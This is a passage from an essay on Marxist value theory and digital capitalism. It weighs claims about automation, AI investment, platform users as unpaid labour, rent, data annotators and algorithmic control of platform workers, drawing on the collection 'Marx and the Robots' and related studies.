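Kurz's claim about the present is harder to defend than a claim about this end point. It requires total value-producing labour to be shrinking, and debt is weak evidence of that because governments and companies borrow for many reasons. Moody (2018), in *High Tech, Low Growth*, notes that the American workforce had kept reaching new highs despite decades of predictions to the contrary. Kurz's defenders could answer that many of the new jobs, such as those in finance or administration, produce no surplus value, but they would then have to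 count the jobs that do. Heinrich adds that Marx himself stopped arguing for a final economic collapse after the crisis of 1857–58 passed without one.

### Why firms were slow to automate

Nesbitt supports his forecast with books and studies that predict vast automation, including Martin Ford's *The Rise of the Robots* and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that about half of American jobs were at risk. Judy Wajcman reviewed some of the same literature in *Automation* (2017), which shares its title with her opening chapter in *Marx and the Robots*. The authors all believed that "this time it is different", but she found little convincing evidence that mass technological unemployment had begun or was about to. Frey and Osborne, for example, had rated whole occupations instead of the separate tasks within them. Wajcman expected digital technology to create more bad jobs rather than reduce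 the number of jobs, and pointed to the data cleaners and content checkers whom technology companies keep off their payrolls.

Repeated false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence, but a new alarm could still be real. In his chapter, Kim Moody goes further by asking what automation costs and what else employers can do. According to Graham-Leigh, Moody finds that manufacturers gained more productivity from lean production, which removes pauses and slack from the working day, than from replacing people with machines.

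Extracts from Moody in the blog notes *moody 10* (2019) give the example of NUMMI, a car plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together in California. From 1986, the time its workers spent working rose from 45 to 57 seconds in each minute. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 7.6 hours of work instead of 6, without any new technology. In Marx's terms, management raised surplus value without advancing more constant capital. Heinrich notes that Marx put harder and longer work first among the factors that counteract a falling rate of profit.

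The same extracts show how unevenly robots had spread. Car making had half of America's 233,305 industrial robots in 2015, yet employment in cars and car parts in January 2017 was 94% of its 1978 peak. Warehouse jobs grew by 83% between 2000 and mid-2017. Moody attributes most manufacturing job losses to recessions and the reorganisation of work, and thinks nobody can precisely separate out the effect of technology.

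He blames weak and unstable profits for the slow pace of automation, since firms invest in machines only when they expect a good return. This complicates the idea that automation leads directly to collapse. If automation lowers the rate of profit, it also removes the incentive to automate, so human labour stays in use for longer.

One of Moody's figures also bears on the argument that the rate of profit falls. The ratio of American GDP to the stock of equipment grew by 1.8% a year in the 1980s and by 0.08% a year from 2010 to 2015. Moody reads this as a slowdown in technical change, but the ratio was still growing. It roughly corresponds to the ceiling in the table, new value divided by constant capital, so at least for American equipment in those 35 years, capital did not grow faster than output.

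Sabine Pfeiffer looked at lightweight robots, which need less investment than the systems Moody discusses. In passages that Graham-Leigh quotes, a head of development says his company had put millions into a robot with no useful applications. Another manufacturer told Pfeiffer that managing directors often buy a robot because a "golf buddy" has one. These are only a few striking interviews, but they suggest that the sale of a robot is poor evidence that it saves labour.

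### Profits, costs and jobs since 2025

All this evidence predates today's AI. Moody thought a large increase in automation would need a long period of stable growth and rising profit rates, but a few companies have invested anyway. In *Technologische Heilsversprechen*, published in the Berlin daily *junge Welt*, Sachenbacher (2026) puts the combined investment of seven American technology companies at about $560 billion. He reports that generative AI was still mostly unprofitable in April 2026, with the profits going mainly to hardware makers such as Nvidia.

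Sachenbacher calls generative AI a "false" productive force. By Marx's standard, a machine is productive if it saves more labour than it requires, and he doubts that generative AI does. The studies he cites predict productivity gains of a few per cent at best over long periods, and employees often report extra work checking and correcting results. His doubt was better founded for the AI of 2025 than it is now, because the labour AI saves and the labour it requires are both changing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

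This fall in price is an extraordinarily fast case of the cheapening of constant capital listed in the table. It lowers total spending only if use grows more slowly than the price falls. Firms that run 13 times as many tasks spend as much as before, and those that run 50 times as many spend almost four times as much. The investment figures suggest that the volume of AI is growing very fast, but they do not show how much living labour it replaces.

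The evidence on jobs is mixed. In a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap could be an early sign of the process Kurz and Nesbitt describe, but their argument depends on a fall in total human labour, and employment can grow elsewhere while young people lose jobs in some occupations.

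Company results are even harder to interpret. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The company still went from an operating profit the quarter before to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

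Supporters of Marx can't use the loss to show that automation destroys profit, nor could opponents have used the profit three months earlier to show the reverse, because one company's costs are another's income. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on computing and loses $1 billion, while its supplier makes $4 billion on the sale. Together they make $3 billion. Some of that may have come at the expense of competitors, or of customers who paid more for computing.

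A test of Marx's claim would have to track the ratio of total profit to total capital over decades, across all firms, including those that lost business to AI. It would also have to separate the effect of automation from the effects of changes in wages, working hours and the business cycle.

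## Platforms, user data and digital labour

Google and Facebook earn very large profits with comparatively few employees. Marxists who deny that servers and algorithms create value have to trace these profits to the labour of the companies' own staff, the people who use the platforms for free, or workers at the firms that advertise there.

Suppose an advertising platform uses up servers, software and electricity worth 100 hours of labour in one day. Its engineers work 200 hours, and their wages buy goods that took 100 hours to make. Users spend 10,000 hours posting, reading and clicking. Advertisers pay the platform the equivalent of 900 hours, which leaves a profit of 700 after costs of 200. The engineers' unpaid labour can account for only 100 hours of that profit, so the dispute is about where the other 600 come from.

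### Users as unpaid workers

The sociologist Sebastian Sevignani wrote the chapter on digital labour and prosumption in *Marx and the Robots*. Prosumption is consumption that also produces something a company uses. It is older than the internet, since customers have long assembled their own furniture and cleared their own tables in fast-food restaurants. On a platform, someone who reads a friend's post also leaves data that help the company target advertisements.

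Sevignani (2017) reports in *Facetten der Debatte über das digitale Arbeiten* that only a minority of users regard their activity on platforms as labour. The others point out that it happens in their free time, is fun, makes no product and brings no wage. He replies that Marxists have often understood labour more broadly, for instance to include unpaid housework. In his model, users work on their own experiences and information with the platform as their tool, and they produce meanings that other people can use. He reserves the term "labour" for people communicating and cooperating, so it does not cover a phone that reports its location, even though this yields data.

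A broad concept of labour does not show that users create value in Marx's sense. The media scholar Christian Fuchs argues that they do, and Sevignani sets out his version of the circuit of capital, in which money turns into commodities and then into more money:

1. The company spends money on servers, software and employees.
2. With these it runs a platform, which is not itself a commodity because users get it free.
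3. The users, with the platform as their equipment, produce data and attention.
4. Employees turn the data into profiles, and the company sells advertising space tailored to them.
5. Advertisers pay when a user sees or clicks on an advertisement, and the company takes in more than it spent.

Fuchs attributes most of the surplus value to the users and a smaller part to the employees. In the example, users would have produced the missing 600 hours. He also calls their exploitation infinite, because the rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by wages. If the platform paid its users 60 of the 600 hours, the rate would be 540/60, or 900%. If it paid them 6, the rate would be 9,900%, and the rate grows without limit as pay approaches zero. But the rate doesn't measure how much users produce, since one unpaid hour would give the same infinite rate as 600.

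Sevignani points to another difficulty. Users do not sell their labour-power, so Fuchs includes in the equation a quantity that never went through the exchange the equation depends on. On a reading of Marx that ties value strictly to exchange, users may produce a surplus for society but no surplus value.

The numbers are also a problem for Fuchs, who links value to the time people spend online. In the example, 10,000 hours of use yield 600 hours of value, or 3.6 minutes of value for each hour online. He could answer that most of that time is not socially necessary for producing the advertising space, but then time online would be a poor measure of the value users create.

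Timo Daum, a physicist and writer on digital capitalism, contributed the chapter on AI as the latest machine of digital capitalism "for now". In *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz*, an essay from the same period, Daum (2018) compares raw data to iron ore. Algorithms refine the data into something a company can sell, and the data also train the algorithms. Users have no say in this and receive no payment. Daum gives the example of Netflix, which used records of its customers' viewing habits to recommend 80% of what they watched.

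The comparison with ore can support either side. Ore in the ground contains no labour, but by the time it reaches the steelworks it contains the miners' labour. Users add value if they resemble the miners, as Fuchs thinks, but not if they resemble the deposit, however much a company extracts from them.

### The market researcher's call

Graham-Leigh denies that being useful to a company amounts to working for it. She argues that people who answer a market researcher's questions by telephone are not performing labour, and that people with a Facebook account have even less claim to be. In her view, users matter to Facebook much more for the insights about them that it can offer advertisers than for the content they create. She makes the same argument about self-service tills, where customers do a task that shops used to pay staff for.

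Flat-pack furniture illustrates how Marx's theory treats work transferred to customers. A factory that leaves 80 hours of assembly to its customers no longer pays wages for those hours, but its furniture also contains 80 fewer hours of labour. Once every factory does the same, the value of the furniture falls accordingly. The customers' work is useful to them but produces no surplus value for the factory.

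The telephone comparison is less convincing for social media, because users do more than answer questions. Their posts attract other users, and without those posts there would be far fewer people to observe. The comparison fits YouTube better. In his dissertation *Datenfabrik YouTube* (2025), Rösch points out that most of the platform's videos come from creators who generally make them for money. He criticises earlier research for concentrating on unpaid users, a focus he traces to the feminist and Italian Marxist debates about housework in the 1970s and 1980s. He treats the creators' videos as raw material from which viewers produce data and attention. Graham-Leigh could accept that the creators work and still regard the viewers as an audience.

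If her objection is right, the 600 hours cannot come from the users and must have another source.

### Rent and the cost of selling

For Marx, the landowner's income comes out of surplus value produced elsewhere. A tenant farmer pays more rent for fertile land because he expects a higher profit from it. Sevignani describes theorists, including Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey, who apply this to social media. A few platforms have almost monopolised access to people's attention, and advertisers give up part of their profits to reach it. In the example, the platform's service contains 300 hours of labour, 100 from equipment and 200 from the engineers. Advertisers pay the equivalent of 900 hours, and the extra 600 is rent, which comes out of surplus value produced by workers at the advertising firms.

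Fuchs objects that attention, unlike land, exists only as long as people are active. This is true, but it doesn't show that their activity creates value. The owner of a shopping street can also charge higher rents when more people walk down it, yet we don't think of the passers-by as the owner's workers. So evidence that platforms earn more when people spend more time on them fits both theories.

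Theorists of "cognitive capitalism", such as Carlo Vercellone, use the word rent differently. They think companies now take the results of creative work instead of organising it, so profit in general is turning into rent and labour time is ceasing to measure value. On this view, platforms do exploit their users, by enclosing what the users have made in common. Rigi objects that this theory cannot explain where the money for the rents comes from.

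In *Digitalisierung als Distributivkraft*, Pfeiffer (2021) looks at what platforms do for other firms. Pfeiffer, a toolmaker before she became a sociologist, complains that researchers overlook how early factories became digital. As an apprentice in the mid-1980s, she measured bent pipes with a computer while the designers in the same company still used drawing boards. For her, the new element in digital capitalism is the development of "distributive forces", which help firms turn the goods they have produced into money. She divides these into advertising and marketing, transport and storage, and control and forecasting.

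A loaf that nobody buys brings the baker no surplus value, however many hours of labour it contains. Firms therefore have a reason to give up some of their surplus value to make sales faster and more certain. This is why advertisers pay platforms even if users create no value and the platform has no monopoly, although a monopoly would let the platform charge more.

Many Marxists hold that work done only to sell things adds no value. Sevignani notes that the platform's paid staff would then be unproductive too, and in the example the advertisers' entire payment of 900 hours would come from surplus value produced elsewhere. Fuchs tries to avoid this by treating advertising as transport, which Marx counted as productive. He says users carry the promise of a product's usefulness to its customers, who are the users themselves. This stretches the idea of transport a long way, because an advertisement,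 unlike a lorry carrying bread, delivers only information about the product.

| Account | Users' 10,000 hours | Source of the 700 hours of profit | Whom the platform exploits in Marx's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Labour that creates value | Users 600, engineers 100 | Users and engineers |
| Graham-Leigh | Not labour | Paid workers, not users | Paid workers only |
| Information rent | Useful activity that creates no value | Advertisers' workers 600, engineers 100 | Engineers |
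| Advertising as a cost of selling | Useful activity that creates no value | Workers elsewhere 700 | No one directly |

The platform's books can't be used to decide between these accounts, because its profit is the same in every row. The accounts differ in what they imply for the economy as a whole. If Fuchs is right, users add 600 hours to society's total surplus value, and the growth of social media helps maintain the general rate of profit. On the last two accounts, the platform's gain is a loss to other firms, unless advertising lets them sell goods that would otherwise have gone unsold.

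### Annotators, writers and chatbot users

Data annotators prepare the data used to train AI models, for example by marking the objects in a picture. *Is That a Sweatshop in Your Pocket?*, an essay on digital labour platforms, compares this work to assembly-line work because it tends to be repetitive and badly paid. In *Zur (Re-)Artikulation des Kapitalismus durch digitale Regulationstechnologien*, Sevignani (2026) lists badly paid data work among the inputs to AI, alongside publicly funded research and society's archive of knowledge.

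Annotators are the easiest case for Marx's theory, because they work for pay and their work goes into a model whose owner sells access to it. If they work 80 hours and their pay buys goods that took 30 hours to make, they produce 50 hours of surplus value, which the AI company may have to share with the platform that hired them. Many are paid by the task rather than the hour, but Marx regarded piece rates as another form of wage.

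When an AI company copies a journalist's articles to train a model, it uses work the journalist did for a newspaper, which paid for the work and sold the result. If the AI company pays nothing, the articles enter its accounts as a free resource, like a scientific discovery that anyone may use. DataEthics' *AI and the Commodification of Collective Knowledge* introduces a 2023 book by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who sees this use of shared knowledge as part of a longer history in which companies study labour in order to automate it.

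AI companies do pay some publishers. Sevignani mentions Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership with the German publisher Axel Springer, and thinks that access to text that journalists have checked is an important reason for such deals. An article contains the same amount of labour whether an AI company copies it free or buys a licence. The price depends on whether the publisher can deny the company access, as Nuss argued about digital goods in general. In Marx's terms, much of a licence fee is therefore rent, and the publisher need not pass any of it on to the journalist.

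Writers may have a justified complaint even if they produced no surplus value for the AI company. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, whose definition Sevignani used in 2017, sets three conditions for exploitation: one group's wealth depends on another's deprivation, the richer group shuts the other out of productive resources, and it appropriates the fruits of the other's labour. AI companies that train on unpaid writing plausibly meet the last condition. The first is less certain, because copying an article does not take it away from its author, but it would hold if the model's output cost authors their income.

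People can improve an AI model by chatting with it. Daum earlier noticed this with voice assistants, whose buyers supply training data through their spoken commands. Sevignani describes the use of AI as prosumption. He gives the example of Meta, which can train models on Instagram pictures that users have already labelled with hashtags, so it does not have to pay annotators.

Suppose that paid annotators need 50 hours to compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and choose the better ones. If users make the same 1,000 choices while chatting, Fuchs can count their time as labour that creates value. Graham-Leigh, who mentions chatbots explicitly, would say that users perform no labour, so the model contains 50 hours less labour than if annotators had made the choices. The choices are equally useful to the company whoever makes them. The difference lies in the terms on which people do the work,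 as with the hired labourer and the slave who dig the same ditch.

Competition would normally remove the extra profit from such a saving, as it did for the first bakery with an AI system. But a competitor with few users can't collect as many free judgements, so the leading company may keep its advantage. Sevignani calls the concentration of knowledge and data in a few companies "intellectual monopolisation", and income from this position looks more like rent than surplus value from users.

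He compares prosumption with housework and other activities that capital uses cheaply or for nothing without turning them into commodities. He can therefore say that AI companies depend on their users without attributing a share of the surplus value to them. He also reports the worry that models deteriorate when trained on other models' output, which would make human contributions necessary. But this would not show that those contributions create value, just as farms' dependence on rain does not show that rain creates value.

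### Control over platform workers

Paid platform workers are clearly working, so researchers have mostly studied how companies control them. In *Marx and the Robots*, Christine Gerber studies the labour process on crowdwork platforms, which distribute tasks online to large numbers of people. Her title, "Old Power in Digital Garb?", raises the possibility that the form of domination is familiar and only the technology is new.

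Felix Gnisa's chapter is about how platforms bring communication under the control of capital. Graham-Leigh found his account of Uber "chilling" because it shows how closely the company can monitor and rate its drivers through the platform. Gnisa's title asks whether platforms are the machine system of the twenty-first century. *The Machine System of Digital Labor Platforms and the Algorithm* (2023) argues that they are, with some allowance for changes in technology. Marx divided machinery into a motor, a transmitting mechanism and a tool. The article treats the algorithm as the transmitting mechanism, the role played in a nineteenth-century mill by the shafts and belts between the engine and the looms.

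Such studies do not need a theory of value, because the problem of control arises from the employment relationship. *Black box or hidden abode?* explains that labour process theory, a Marxist approach to studying management, starts from the fact that employers buy a person's ability to work and not a fixed amount of work. They therefore have to find ways of getting the work done. Suppose new ratings and penalties lead a driver to carry passengers for seven hours of a ten-hour shift instead of six. A researcher can record the rules, the extra hour and the driver's pay without deciding whether labour time governs the price of the ride or whether the company's income is profit or rent.

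In her chapter, Phoebe Moore connects tracking technologies at work with anxiety, burnout and overwork. These harms to workers would also be just as bad if Marx had been wrong about value.

Researchers can examine control over unpaid users in a similar way. Sevignani describes how Facebook put sponsored stories among friends' posts and collected data through "like" buttons on other websites. Users can leave, which is a strong argument against calling this control, but their contacts remain on Facebook. Drivers usually have a much stronger reason to accept a platform's rules, because they lose an income if they leave.

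Users have nevertheless resisted surveillance. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, went to court to limit Facebook's. Sevignani interprets such conflicts as a sign that producing advertising intrudes on what people want to do online. Graham-Leigh denies that users produce any surplus value, but agrees with Sevignani that struggles over privacy and surveillance are important.
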